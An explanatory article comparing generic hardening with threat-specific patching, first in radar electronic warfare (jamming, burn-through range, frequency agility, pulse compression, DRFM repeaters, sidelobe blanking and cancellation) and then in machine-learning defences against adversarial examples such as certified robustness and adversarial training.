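# Generic hardening and threat-specific patching in radar and in machine learning

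## What do generic hardening and threat-specific patching mean?

Generic hardening and threat-specific patching are two ways of defending a system against an opponent who wants to mislead or disable it. Generic hardening is protection built in beforehand that hinders a whole class of attackers, whoever they turn out to be. A threat-specific patch is a change made to defeat one known attack. Radar designers have had to choose between the two, or use both, since the Second World War, when air forces began transmitting radio signals that hid their aircraft from enemy radar. Machine-learning researchers faced a similar choice in the 2010s, when they found that tiny deliberate changes to a picture could make an otherwise accurate image classifier misclassify it.

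### Radar and jamming

A radar transmits a short pulse of radio energy and receives the echo from whatever the pulse strikes. The delay between the pulse and the echo gives the range. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so an echo that arrives 200 microseconds after the pulse has made a round trip of 60 kilometres, and the object is 30 kilometres away. The antenna's direction gives the bearing. The Doppler shift, a small change in the echo's frequency caused by the object's motion, gives the object's speed towards or away from the radar.

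A radar antenna sends and receives most of its energy through a main beam, but it remains somewhat sensitive in other directions, called sidelobes. Sidelobes are usually more than 30 decibels (a factor of 1,000) below the main beam, according to the US Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division's *Electronic Warfare and Radar Systems Engineering Handbook* (2012). A strong enough transmitter can still get a signal in through a sidelobe while the main beam points somewhere else.

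*Electronic Warfare Systems Test and Evaluation* (Masters, 1981), a textbook for the US Naval Test Pilot School, sorts jammers by what they do to the radar echo. Noise jamming hides the echo in noise, while deception jamming leaves it in place and adds false echoes that give the radar a wrong range, speed or direction.

A noise jammer needs to know only the radar's location and frequency, and sometimes only roughly, but it uses more power as a result. If the operator knows the frequency well, a spot jammer can concentrate its noise in a band perhaps one or two per cent as wide as that frequency. A barrage jammer covers more than ten per cent, so it can reach radars whose exact frequency the operator does not know, but it spreads its power thinly and can waste most of it. In the Navy handbook's example, a 500-watt barrage jammer covering 200 megahertz puts 2.5 watts into each megahertz, so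 only 7.5 watts of its output falls within the band of a radar receiver 3 megahertz wide. A swept jammer moves a narrow band of noise across a wide range of frequencies, which leaves each radar unjammed between passes.

Deception takes far less power because the jammer, like the radar, transmits in pulses. The radar's operators also may not notice it. But the false echo has to match the real one in frequency, pulse width, repetition rate and scan pattern. Masters calls the need for detailed, continuously updated information the method's most important disadvantage.

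Range-gate pull-off is a standard deception technique. A radar that has locked on to a target accepts signals only from a narrow interval of range around that target, called the range gate. The jammer first returns a stronger copy of each pulse together with the true echo, and the receiver lowers its sensitivity to match the stronger signal. The jammer then delays each copy a little more than the last, and the gate follows the copies away from the aircraft. When the jammer switches off, the gate contains only noise and the radar has to search again.

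Modern deception jammers rely on digital radio frequency memory (DRFM), which the survey *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (2025) dates to the 1990s. A DRFM samples the incoming pulse, stores it digitally, alters its delay or Doppler shift and replays an almost perfect copy. *AWSPNet* (2025), a paper on recognising radar targets under jamming, describes a version that works in slices. It detects the rising edge of a pulse, then repeatedly stores part of the signal, modifies it and sends it back until the pulse ends. Because the copy comes from the radar's own transmission, it keeps the fine structure of the waveform even if nobody has studied it beforehand. DRFM therefore removes part of the intelligence burden that Masters described.

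EMSOpedia's *Digital Radio Frequency Memory DRFM for ECM applications* explains that if the radar's pulses keep changing, the jammer still has to receive each one before it can copy it. A jammer that waits for the whole pulse cannot place a false target closer than one pulse width behind itself, which is 1.5 kilometres for a ten-microsecond pulse. The jammer can shorten the wait by copying the pulse in slices.

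### The jam-to-signal ratio and burn-through range

A jammer on the aircraft it protects has an advantage over the radar because its signal travels only one way. The radar's pulse spreads out on its way to the aircraft, and the echo spreads out again on its way back, so the echo's strength at the receiver falls with the fourth power of the range. The jamming signal's strength falls only with the square. The Federation of American Scientists' *Countermeasures*, a chapter from a naval weapons textbook, calls this advantage "leverage".

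The jam-to-signal ratio, J/S, measures the result: jamming power divided by echo power at the radar receiver. Let Pₜ and Gₜ be the radar's transmitter power and antenna gain (how strongly the antenna concentrates energy in the chosen direction), Pⱼ and Gⱼ the same quantities for the jammer, Gᵣ the gain of the radar's receiving antenna, λ the wavelength, R the range, and σ the aircraft's radar cross-section, an area that expresses how strongly it reflects. The Navy handbook then gives

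S = Pₜ Gₜ Gᵣ λ² σ / ((4π)³ R⁴)

J = Pⱼ Gⱼ Gᵣ λ² / ((4π)² R²)

and, by division,

J/S = 4π R² Pⱼ Gⱼ / (Pₜ Gₜ σ).

These formulas assume that all the jamming power falls within the receiver's band. For a barrage jammer, any power outside the band has to be subtracted. The wavelength and the receiving antenna's gain cancel out of the ratio because both signals arrive from the same direction through the same antenna.

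In the handbook's worked example, a radar with a 10-kilowatt transmitter illuminates an aircraft with a cross-section of 9 square metres from 31 kilometres away. The aircraft's jammer puts out only one watt, and its cable losses exceed its antenna gain. Even so, the jamming reaches the radar 6.25 decibels above the echo, or about four times as strong.

The advantage shrinks as the aircraft approaches. Halving the range multiplies the echo by sixteen and the jamming by four, so J/S drops to a quarter. At some point the echo becomes strong enough for the radar to detect it despite the jamming, and engineers call that distance the burn-through range. If M is the highest J/S at which the radar can still detect the target, the burn-through range is

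R_B = √( M Pₜ Gₜ σ / (4π Pⱼ Gⱼ) ).

In the example, a radar that needs an echo as strong as the jamming (M = 1) detects the aircraft at about 15 kilometres. A radar that tolerates ten times as much jamming as echo (M = 10) detects it at about 48 kilometres, so the one-watt jammer no longer hides the aircraft at 31 kilometres. Burn-through range varies with the square root of the ratio of radar power to jammer power, so a jammer needs four times the power to halve the range, and a radar needs four times the power to double it.

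Burn-through range is a standard for comparison, but in practice it is never constant. According to the Federation of American Scientists' chapter, the cross-section of an aircraft or ship can vary by up to 1,000 to 1, depending on which side faces the radar. By the formula, that alone can change the range by a factor of about 32. The range also depends on where the jammer is. A stand-off jammer, which stays outside the reach of enemy weapons while other aircraft attack, loses much of its advantage because an attacker's echo grows sixteenfold when it halves its distance to the radar, while the jamming stays the same. Unless the jammer is in line with the attackers, its signal also has to enter through the radar's sidelobes.

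### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier is a program that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness values of a picture's pixels, and returns a label. A training procedure adjusts the classifier's internal values until its labels agree with a large set of labelled examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output. The alteration is often too small for a person to notice.

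Any claim that a model resists such inputs depends on a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can do. Researchers most often express it as a maximum size of change, written ε (epsilon), in a particular norm, which is a rule for measuring size. The L2 norm is the straight-line length of the change, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each input value. The L∞ norm ("L-infinity") is the size of the largest change to any single input value.

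A toy classifier with three inputs illustrates the difference. Suppose it computes 2a − b + 2c from the brightness values a, b and c, and returns "ship" when the result exceeds 1.42. The input (0.5, 0.3, 0.4) scores 1.50, so the classifier returns "ship". An attacker changes the three values by −0.02, +0.01 and −0.02, which lowers the score to 1.41, and the classifier no longer returns "ship". The L2 norm of this change is √(0.0004 + 0.0001 + 0.0004) = 0.03, and its L∞ norm is 0.02.

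If the threshold is lowered to 1.405, a change with an L2 norm of 0.03 or less can no longer defeat the classifier, because it can reduce the score only to 1.41. But an attacker with an L∞ limit of 0.02 can change every number by 0.02, and the change (−0.02, +0.02, −0.02) reduces the score to 1.40. On this input, the model therefore withstands every attack under the L2 threat model but fails under the L∞ one, even though the L∞ model has the smaller ε. The L2 change that a given L∞ limit permits grows with the size of the input. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, and an L∞ limit of 0.03 permits an L2 change of up to about 1.66.

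Neither norm covers everything a real opponent might do. Rotating a picture or putting a sticker on a road sign can be a very large change under both norms, although a person would still read the sign correctly. Radar has no agreed counterpart to ε. The closest equivalent is the physical limit on how much power an aircraft can supply to its jammer, which is set by engineering rather than by definition.

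A threat model also states what the attacker knows. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the altered input to beat a defence they know about, so a defence that has stopped only attacks designed for undefended models has passed an easy test. Radar engineers assume that attackers will adapt. Masters includes a radar's protective measures among the characteristics that a jammer's side should find out, along with its frequency, scan pattern and pulse width.

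### The two approaches

Radar engineers call measures that keep a radar working under jamming electronic protection. Older texts, including Masters, call them electronic counter-countermeasures (ECCM). Because both jamming and protection techniques change quickly, Masters says the designer must build in maximum resistance to interfering signals in general, respond rapidly to new jamming practices, and anticipate future ones where possible.

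Generic hardening means building in resistance to interference in general, and patching means responding to a new practice. Anticipation can be either, since a designer who foresees one particular jammer may prepare a narrow fix early. Masters adds that response and anticipation both depend greatly on reconnaissance, because someone has to intercept the enemy's signals and work out what they do. General resistance depends on it much less. Jamming often resembles natural noise, so a design that makes the echo stand out as much as possible from noise will usually resist jamming too, even if its designer has no particular jammer in mind.

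Generic hardening and threat-specific patching differ mainly in how much the protection depends on the details of one attack. Whether the protection is part of the original design or added later matters less, because a narrow fix stays narrow when it moves into the original design. According to the Federation of American Scientists' chapter, many signal-processing techniques in radar receivers began as "fixes" that engineers added to radars already in service, and later designs included them from the start.

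In the burn-through formula, M is the jamming that a radar can tolerate, and it varies with the jamming technique. The Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division stresses that different techniques may need quite different ratios to work against the same radar. A generic measure raises M, or cuts the jamming that reaches the receiver, for many techniques at once, while a patch raises M for only one. Most measures fall between the two, and even the broadest has a limit. For example, more transmitter power helps against every noise jammer, but Masters remarks that this lasts only until the jammer's power goes up too.

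The main advantage of a patch is speed. Crews can modify operating procedures in the field, which Masters considers an often decisive advantage over hardware. The Federation of American Scientists' chapter ranks a skilled operator above any device because automatic processing can handle only the kinds of interference its designers foresaw. Both texts teach principles and offer few measured results. Masters left out equipment then in use because most information about it was classified, and this secrecy limits how confidently outsiders can judge which approach has worked better in radar.

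The same labels seem to fit two defences in machine learning. Certified robustness provides a proof that a model's output does not change within a stated distance (the certified radius) of a given input. The proof covers every attack within that distance, including attacks nobody has invented yet, so certified robustness sounds like generic hardening. Adversarial training trains a model on attacked inputs that developers generate during training. A particular attack method produces those inputs, so adversarial training sounds like a patch against that method.

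Certified robustness may not count as generic hardening, because the toy classifier was immune to every L2 change of 0.03 but not to an L∞ change of 0.02. It is also doubtful that adversarial training is threat-specific patching, since a model trained against one strong attack may also resist others that share its limit on the size of the change. Whether certified robustness corresponds to Masters's resistance to interference in general, and adversarial training to his rapid response, depends on what each defence assumes about the attacker and how it fails when the assumption is wrong.

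## How do frequency agility and spread spectrum weaken an unknown jammer?

Frequency agility and spread spectrum both keep a jammer from concentrating its power on a narrow band. An agile radar changes its transmitting frequency often and unpredictably, while a spread-spectrum radar spreads each pulse over a far wider band than a plain pulse of the same length needs. A designer can build in either without knowing which jammer the radar will face, so both look like generic hardening. How well they work depends on how quickly the jammer reacts and whether it can copy what it receives.

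### Agility and Doppler processing

A radar with pulse-to-pulse agility sends every pulse on a new frequency, picked at random or from a programmed schedule. With batch-to-batch agility, it sends a group of pulses on one frequency, processes their echoes together, then moves to another. Changing frequency with every pulse leaves the jammer less time to find it, but disrupts Doppler processing, which radars use to separate moving aircraft from the ground behind them.

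Doppler processing compares the phase of successive echoes, which is the point each wave has reached in its cycle. The phase depends on how many wavelengths fit into the round trip. Suppose a radar transmits at 10 gigahertz, a wavelength of 3 centimetres, and sends a pulse every tenth of a millisecond. A helicopter approaching at 30 metres per second moves 3 millimetres between pulses. The round trip shrinks by 6 millimetres, so the phase shifts by a fifth of a cycle each time. A hillside's echo keeps the same phase, so the receiver can subtract it.

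If the radar raises its frequency by 10 megahertz for the next pulse, the round trip contains one extra wavelength for every 15 metres of range, or 2,000 for a target at 30 kilometres. The receiver cannot separate the phase change caused by the hop from that caused by the helicopter unless it already has the range to within a small fraction of 15 metres. The phase of the hillside's echo also jumps, so simple subtraction no longer removes that echo.

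Frequency hopping can reduce a radar's accuracy in measuring a single target's speed only slightly. Thornton (2026), in *Velocity Information Geometry of Coherent Intra-CPI Waveform Agility*, calculated the lowest error a radar could achieve when measuring one target's speed in plain noise. Hopping multiplies the minimum variance by roughly 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between frequency and time. Random hops make r nearly zero, and the increase in variance shrinks as the number of pulses grows. A sequence that climbs almost steadily, with r = 0.9, raises the variance about fivefold because the phase changes from the hops resemble those from motion. Smaller hops do little to reduce this increase, and they make it larger if the sequence is a perfect ramp. A random sequence is also the hardest for a jammer to predict, so it is the best choice for both accuracy and protection.

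Frequency agility causes more trouble when there are several targets. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Frequency Agile Radar via Compressed Sensing*, compared an agile radar with a hypothetical one that transmits on every frequency in every pulse. The agile radar collects data at only one frequency per pulse, and the missing data produce a floor of spurious responses around each strong target, which can hide a weak one. With 512 pulses and 32 frequency bands, the receiver must estimate the echo strength at 16,384 combinations of range and speed from 512 measurements.

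Compressed sensing is a partial repair that looks for the smallest set of targets that could have produced the echoes. It works if most of the 16,384 combinations are empty. Huang and colleagues proved that an ideal search could recover up to half as many targets as there are pulses, or 256 in this case, but such a search is generally too slow. For a practical algorithm, the guaranteed number grows only with about the square root of the number of pulses, and comes to about seven targets if constants are ignored. Their prototype recovered the range profile and speed of a moving car in a field test, but that is an easy case. The method is less suited to a radar pointed down at terrain that returns echoes from almost everywhere.

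Batch-to-batch agility avoids most of this because the frequency stays constant while the receiver compares phases. But it also gives the jammer a whole batch to find the frequency and tune to it.

Frequency agility causes a further problem in radars with large digital antennas. To save computing, their processors often combine the signals from all the elements into beams and use only the few nearest the target. The target's position among the beams depends on the frequency, so it moves at every hop. Mukwayi, van Wyk and McDonald (2026), in *Placing the Beamspace Window on a Hopping Carrier*, simulated an array of 1,024 elements hopping between 4 and 8 gigahertz against three noise jammers. For a target about 33 degrees off the antenna's axis, a processor that kept its original set of beams lost 39 to 60 decibels at the worst frequency, depending on how many beams it used. Re-centring the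 set at each hop cut the loss to between 0.6 and 2.5 decibels and increased the computation needed to form the beams by about a fifth. An engineer who adds agility to an existing radar may therefore have to change its other defences too.

### What agility gains against noise

Frequency agility weakens a jammer because the jammer's power is limited. The Navy handbook's example uses a 500-watt noise jammer. If its operator knows the radar's frequency to within 10 megahertz, the jammer can transmit 50 watts in each megahertz. If the radar may appear anywhere in a 500-megahertz band, an operator who wants to jam every pulse has to cover the whole band, and the density falls 50-fold, or 17 decibels, to 1 watt per megahertz. A receiver 3 megahertz wide then admits noise from 3 watts of the jammer's output instead of 150.

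When the jammer is on the target, burn-through range is inversely proportional to the square root of the jamming power in the receiver's band. Cutting that power 50-fold multiplies the range by √50, or about 7.1, so a radar that could detect the aircraft at 10 kilometres can detect it at 71. Against a stand-off jammer at a fixed distance, only the echo's strength changes as the target approaches, so the same cut multiplies the range by just the fourth root of 50, or about 2.7, from 10 kilometres to 27.

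These figures assume that the jammer's total power is fixed and evenly spread, and that its operator can neither predict the next frequency nor follow it. They also assume that the radar performs and the target reflects equally well across the 500 megahertz, and that jamming is the only noise that matters. In practice, the receiver's own noise prevents hopping from extending a radar's range beyond its unjammed range. Any loss in processing also reduces the advantage. If giving up Doppler processing reduced the tolerable jamming tenfold, the net advantage would be fivefold instead of 50-fold, and the range against a self-protection jammer would grow only 2.2 times.

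The operator could also keep all the noise in one 10-megahertz channel and wait for the radar to use it. With 50 channels and random hopping, this hits one pulse in 50 at full strength. The average jamming power is the same as before, but the receiver can discard the spoiled pulse and use the other 49. How each side should then choose its channels is a problem in game theory.

According to *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems*, agility has made noise jamming of search radars less effective unless the jammer radiates very high power. Generating many false targets takes less power, so agility has made deception relatively more attractive. Agility is also less effective against deception than against noise jamming.

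### Spreading a single pulse

Radars use spread spectrum mainly in the form of pulse compression. A long pulse carries more energy than a short one of the same peak power, but it makes targets at similar ranges harder to separate. A plain 50-microsecond pulse cannot separate two targets less than 7.5 kilometres apart in range. Pulse compression gives the long pulse an internal pattern, so that the receiver can squeeze the echo into a short spike. The pattern is often a chirp, in which the frequency rises or falls steadily through the pulse, but it can also be a code that switches the phase of the wave at set intervals.

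The receiver uses a matched filter, which slides a stored copy of the transmitted pulse along the incoming signal, multiplies the two and adds up the products. If the 50-microsecond pulse has a bandwidth of 2 megahertz, its time-bandwidth product is 50 × 2 = 100, so it has about 100 independent segments. When the stored copy lines up with an echo, all 100 products have the same sign and the amplitude grows 100 times, so the power grows 10,000 times. Noise is unrelated to the copy, so its products partly cancel and its power grows only 100 times. The filter therefore improves the ratio of echo to noise by a factor of 100, or 20 decibels. It also shortens the echo to about half a microsecond, which lets the radar separate targets 75 metres apart.

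The 20 decibels are the improvement from the filter's input to its output. Thornton notes that, for a given pulse energy, the peak ratio of echo to noise after matched filtering does not depend on the bandwidth. A barrage jammer that already covers 200 megahertz is therefore no less effective against a coded pulse than against a plain pulse with the same energy. The code helps against such a jammer only because it lets the radar use long, energetic pulses without losing range resolution.

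A wider pulse bandwidth weakens a spot jammer. A plain 50-microsecond pulse occupies only about 20 kilohertz, and a precisely tuned jammer could in principle put all its noise there. If the pulse occupies 2 megahertz, the jammer has to spread the same power over 100 times the band. Spread spectrum dilutes the jammer's power this way within a pulse, as frequency agility does across pulses. An agile radar can use both at once by sending a coded pulse on each new frequency.

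A jammer can still overwhelm the processing gain if it has enough power and times its noise well. *Adaptive Detection of Coherent Radar Targets in the Presence of Noise Jamming* (2019) examines noise cover pulses. To produce them, a jammer measures several radar pulses, estimates their width and repetition interval, and predicts when the next one will arrive. It then transmits noise only while that pulse is passing, with enough power to mask the echo even after compression. Irregular pulse intervals make the prediction harder, but a jammer that can react quickly enough has little need to predict.

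### A jammer that follows the hops

Frequency agility depends on changing frequency faster than the jammer's receiver can follow. *Analysis of ECCM characteristics of frequency agile radar systems* (1979), a conference paper on radars with mechanically tuned transmitters, concluded that fast tuning and well-designed pulse patterns would be of substantial value even against sophisticated jammers. Jammers have since become much faster. In *Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization*, Liu, Pu and colleagues (2026) write that a modern jammer can detect a radar's frequency in tens of nanoseconds.

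A jammer on the target aircraft can defeat pulse-to-pulse agility if it retunes fast enough. If it detects the new frequency and retunes in 50 nanoseconds, its noise leaves the aircraft 50 nanoseconds after the start of the echo and covers the remaining 99.9 per cent of a 50-microsecond pulse. The jammer can then concentrate its noise in a narrow band again, which removes the 17 decibels the radar gained from hopping.

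A stand-off jammer cannot do the same, however fast its electronics are. Suppose it is 15 kilometres farther from the radar than the attacking aircraft. The pulse reaches the jammer 50 microseconds after it reaches the aircraft, and the jammer's reply takes 50 microseconds longer to return than the echo does. The noise therefore arrives 100 microseconds after the start of the echo, and a 50-microsecond echo has already ended by then. To cover that echo, the jammer would have to start transmitting before it received the pulse, which requires guessing the frequency correctly. Pulse-to-pulse agility therefore still protects the radar's view of aircraft that are much closer to the radar than the jammer is.

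Simulations can hide the importance of reaction time. In MathWorks' *Frequency Agility in Radar, Communications, and EW Systems* (2021), a software vendor's worked example, an aircraft about 8 kilometres away uses a 5-watt jammer to send a false echo to a 500-watt radar. When the radar moves its frequency by 500 kilohertz, a filter removes the false echo and leaves the real one. But the simulated jammer stays on the old frequency, so the example shows how the filter works without testing agility against a jammer that follows. According to the documentation, the protection lasts only until the jammer acquires the new frequency, and the latest hardware dramatically reduces the time it needs to analyse a signal.

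Radar designers have responded by changing frequency within the pulse. Liu and colleagues model a pulse divided into subpulses, each on its own frequency. In one simulated example, the radar uses offsets of 6, 14, 14 and 22 megahertz, and the jammer replies with 6, 6, 14 and 14. The jammer matches the first subpulse, then copies the radar's previous frequency each time. It therefore misses the second and fourth subpulses and hits the third only because the radar repeated a frequency. Changing frequency within the pulse restores some protection as long as each subpulse ends before the jammer can respond to it. A jammer that needs only tens of nanoseconds to respond could do so within all but the shortest subpulses.

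### A copy that gains as much as the echo

Pulse compression fails in a different way, because its gain depends on the jammer's signal being unrelated to the stored copy of the pulse. That was a sound assumption in the 1970s, when pulse compression and other coherent methods spread. According to *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems*, repeater jammers of the time could steal range gates but could not exploit the gain from coherent processing. Engineers developed DRFM to overcome that limitation.

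A DRFM's output is a recording of the radar's own pulse, so all 100 products in the matched filter line up for the copy just as they do for the echo. In the Navy handbook's example, the jamming reaches the radar 6.25 decibels above the echo. If the jamming is noise covering the 2-megahertz band, pulse compression leaves it 13.75 decibels below the echo. A full DRFM copy stays 6.25 decibels above the echo, so the jammer regains the full 20 decibels without transmitting more power.

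Partial copies also benefit, including those from interrupted-sampling repeater jamming, which copies a pulse in slices. A copy that contains half the pulse produces a peak with half the amplitude and a quarter of the power, so the jammer has to transmit four times the power to match a full copy. This is a loss of 6 decibels, much less than the 20 that a noise jammer loses. *Waveform-Domain Complementary Signal Sets for Interrupted Sampling Repeater Jamming Suppression* (2024) describes how genuine and false peaks appear together in the radar's range profile.

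Chirps have an extra weakness because a frequency shift moves the matched filter's output peak, much as a delay would. In the 50-microsecond pulse, the frequency changes by 40 kilohertz every microsecond, so shifting a copy by 400 kilohertz moves its peak by about 10 microseconds, or 1.5 kilometres of apparent range. *Anti-interrupted sampling repeater jamming via linear canonical Wigner distribution lightweight LFM detection* (2025) explains that the jammer can use this to place false targets ahead of the real one as well as behind it. The shift can cancel the jammer's delay from recording the pulse.

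Wide bandwidth alone may not prevent copying either. *Microwave photonic radar jamming and target detection integration* (2026) describes laboratory tests against a radar using pulse compression, with jamming waveforms that spanned 26 to 28 gigahertz, a thousand times the bandwidth of the example pulse. Jamming is much easier on a laboratory bench than from an aircraft, but the tests suggest that designers should not rely on bandwidth to stop a jammer from copying a waveform.

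Frequency agility does little to stop a jammer that copies each pulse it receives. In range-gate pull-off, the false echo comes after the real one, so the jammer can wait for each pulse and copy whatever frequency the radar has chosen. *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* reports that pull-off remains effective against frequency-agile radars and radars with random pulse intervals. The reverse technique, range-gate pull-in, makes the target appear closer, so the false echo has to arrive before the real one. The jammer must predict the next pulse to do this, so agility makes pull-in much less practical.

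### Pulse diversity

Pulse diversity makes the whole waveform unpredictable, as well as its frequency. The radar may change the slope of a chirp, the starting phase of a pulse, or the code inside it, and the receiver adjusts its matched filter accordingly. A copy of an earlier pulse then no longer matches the filter.

If a radar sends identical pulses one millisecond apart, a jammer can create a false target 1.5 kilometres closer than itself by storing one pulse and replaying it 0.99 milliseconds later. The copy reaches the radar 10 microseconds before the echo of the next pulse, and the receiver treats it as a nearer target. If the next pulse has an unrelated code, the filter's 100 products no longer line up for the old copy. The copy's peak is then about 20 decibels lower on average, which makes it little more effective than noise. Pulse diversity therefore restores the advantage that DRFM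 removed, but only against copies of earlier pulses.

Changing the waveform between pulses does not affect a copy of the current pulse. To disrupt a jammer that copies the pulse in slices, the radar also has to vary the frequency or phase within the pulse, so that each slice matches the others poorly. *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* recommends changes between pulses against full-pulse replay and changes within them against interrupted sampling. A jammer that records the entire current pulse and returns it late still matches it perfectly and can place false targets behind itself.

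Pulse diversity also makes the receiver's processing harder. Conventional matched filtering and Doppler processing work best when the pulses are alike, and varying them raises spurious responses that can hide targets. Compressed sensing reduces these responses, but according to the survey it requires a lot of computing, makes errors when targets fall between the points of the search grid, and is sensitive to wrong assumptions about how many targets there are. Another approach, precoding, arranges the pulses in a structured sequence that the receiver can process with less computing than compressed sensing needs, but a capable jammer may learn the structure and exploit it.

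Varying the bandwidth from pulse to pulse changes the shape of the compressed echo, which disturbs comparisons between pulses. Thornton analyses a filter that gives every pulse the shape of the one with the narrowest bandwidth, and finds that the loss grows roughly in proportion to the extra bandwidth. A pulse with four times the narrowest bandwidth would lose about 6 decibels. The processing causes this loss, since a matched filter would have kept the energy.

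Several newer defences depend on the details of the jammer. *Waveform and Filter Design for Integrated Sensing and Communication* (2025) designs the pulse and the receiving filter together, so that the filter responds weakly to partial and repeated copies of the pulse. Its model includes how long the jammer samples and how many times it replays each slice, so if the jammer changes its timing, the design no longer matches the jamming. *Waveform-Domain Complementary Signal Sets* finds that published counters to interrupted sampling have the same dependence, since most begin by recognising the jamming and estimating its parameters. Engineers increasingly train neural networks to do this.

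Removing the jammed parts of the signal can also do damage. A receiver can set the strongest samples to zero, assuming they came from the jammer. But *Robust HRRP Recognition under Interrupted Sampling Repeater Jamming* (2025) shows that the regular gaps this leaves create evenly spaced false peaks in the target's range profile, which make the target harder to identify. *Waveform-Domain Adaptive Matched Filtering for Suppressing Interrupted-Sampling Repeater Jamming* (2023) describes a gentler method that examines the filter's products before adding them up, because an interrupted copy matches only part of the pulse, whereas an echo matches all of it. This method relies less on the jammer's exact timing, but it would not expose a complete copy.

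Frequency agility, spread spectrum and pulse diversity are therefore generic defenses only against jammers with limited speed and knowledge. They work against noise jammers that cannot follow or predict the radar, regardless of who built the jammer. Against a stand-off jammer, part of the protection comes from the travel time of radio waves, which better electronics cannot shorten. A jammer on the target does not face this delay, so the protection lasts only while its hardware is too slow to measure and copy the pulse.

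## How do sidelobe blanking, sidelobe cancellation and home-on-jam work?

Sidelobe blanking, sidelobe cancellation and home-on-jam all use the direction the jamming comes from. A sidelobe blanker discards pulses that enter through the antenna's sidelobes, a sidelobe canceller subtracts noise that enters through them, and a home-on-jam missile flies towards the jammer. All three resemble generic hardening because a designer can build them in without knowing the jammer's waveform. However, each works only against jammers in certain positions.

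A simpler defence is to reduce the sidelobes themselves. In his chapter of Skolnik's *Radar Handbook* (1990), Alfonso Farina writes that antennas with electronically steered beams could readily keep their highest sidelobe 30 to 35 decibels below the main beam. Reaching 45 decibels required keeping phase errors across the antenna to about 5 degrees or less, which at the time generally meant turning the antenna mechanically. Lowering the sidelobes weakens any signal that enters through them, but it also widens the main beam unless the antenna is made larger.

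### Sidelobe blanking

A sidelobe blanker adds a small auxiliary antenna with its own receiver. The auxiliary is more sensitive than the main antenna's sidelobes but much less sensitive than its main beam. A circuit compares the power in the two channels. If the auxiliary channel has more power, the signal must have come from outside the main beam, so a gate shuts off the main channel.

Suppose the main beam has a gain of 35 dBi (decibels relative to an ideal antenna that radiates equally in every direction), its strongest sidelobe has a gain of 10 dBi, and the auxiliary has a gain of 14 dBi. A jammer's pulse arriving through that sidelobe is 4 decibels, or 2.5 times, stronger in the auxiliary, so the gate closes. An echo arriving through the main beam is 21 decibels, or about 126 times, stronger in the main channel, so it passes. Neither more jamming power nor a perfect copy of the radar's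 waveform gets the false pulse through, because neither changes the ratio between the signals in the two channels.

The blanker repeats the comparison for every pulse and every range bin, a short interval of delay corresponding to one step in range. It can therefore remove a false target at 40 kilometres and leave a real one at 30. If both fall into the same bin, the real target can disappear as well. With the gains above, and a gate that closes whenever the auxiliary channel is stronger, a false pulse with about two-thirds of the echo's power in the main channel is enough to blank the bin, assuming the powers add.

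Masters uses "sidelobe cancellation" to mean what is now called sidelobe blanking. He describes an omnidirectional "guard" antenna and a circuit that rejects any signal weaker in the main antenna than in the guard. The circuit does not subtract the guard signal from the main one, as a canceller would.

The designer has to choose how much stronger the signal in the auxiliary channel must be than the signal in the main channel before the gate closes. Receiver noise makes this a compromise. If both channels have equal noise and the gate closes at a power ratio of 1, the blanker will discard a genuine echo with twice the main channel's noise power about 18 per cent of the time, because noise in the auxiliary exceeds the main channel's total. Raising the ratio to 2, or 3 decibels, halves this loss to about 9 per cent. But a pulse through the strongest sidelobe then exceeds the threshold by only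 1 decibel, so noise lets more false pulses through.

A higher auxiliary gain would restore the margin against false pulses, but the auxiliary would also pick up more of each real echo. The blanker would then reject more targets near the edge of the main beam, where the main antenna's gain falls off.

In Farina's account, the designer fixes the chance of blanking a jammer and the chance of a false alarm from noise, then tries to detect as many real targets as possible. The design should also limit the chance that a jammer creates a false target, the chance of blanking a real target, and the detection loss, the extra echo strength the radar needs because of the blanker. No single setting is best for all of these.

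Blanking removes little data when the interference is brief. *SETI@home* (2025), a paper on a project that searched radio-telescope data for signals from other civilisations, describes interference from several strong radars near the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico. A small dedicated antenna detected the radar pulses, and software later replaced the affected data with random noise. The system did not need to compare two channels, because any radar pulse was unwanted. The radars transmitted only a small part of the time, so blanking reduced the telescope's sensitivity by about 2.5 per cent.

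The project also used a second blanker, a program that searched the data for five known radar pulse patterns. It was closer to a threat-specific patch, because it could have missed a radar with a different pattern.

Sidelobe blankers don't work against continuous noise. If the noise enters through a sidelobe, the auxiliary channel's signal is stronger than the main channel's in almost every range bin, so the blanker discards those bins, and real echoes are lost with the jamming. Yan, Addabbo and colleagues therefore recommend blankers only for pulsed interference in *New ECCM Techniques Against Noise-like and/or Coherent Interferers* (2019).

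A jammer that sends many false pulses can produce part of the same effect. Suppose a radar transmits a 50-microsecond pulse every millisecond. If the blanker compares the channels before pulse compression, 20 false pulses in a row blank the whole interval. If both channels compress the pulses first, each false pulse shrinks to about half a microsecond, and the 20 pulses blank only 1 per cent of the interval.

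### Sidelobe cancellation

A sidelobe canceller can deal with continuous noise because it subtracts the jamming and leaves the main channel open. The auxiliary antenna receives the same noise as the sidelobe, but with a different strength and phase. The canceller adjusts the auxiliary's signal to match the noise in the main channel, then subtracts it.

With the gains in the blanking example, the noise is 4 decibels stronger in the auxiliary, so the canceller has to multiply its amplitude there by about 0.63 and shift its phase. Both corrections depend on the jammer's direction, but the radar can find them without knowing that direction beforehand, by minimising the power left after subtraction.

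Let m be the signal in the main channel, a the signal in the auxiliary, and w the weight, a complex number that represents the change in amplitude and phase. The canceller's output is

z = m − w a.

If E means the average over time and an asterisk means the complex conjugate, the weight that leaves the least power is

w = E(m a*) / E(|a|²).

The result depends on ρ, the correlation coefficient between the two channels. Its squared magnitude, |ρ|², is the share of the main channel's jamming power that the canceller can reproduce from the auxiliary. The rest remains, so the cancellation ratio, which is the jamming power before cancellation divided by the power afterwards, is

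1 / (1 − |ρ|²).

If |ρ|² is 0.99, 1 per cent of the jamming remains and the ratio is 100, or 20 decibels. If |ρ|² is 0.999, 0.1 per cent remains and the ratio is 1,000, or 30 decibels. High ratios therefore require the channels to match almost perfectly.

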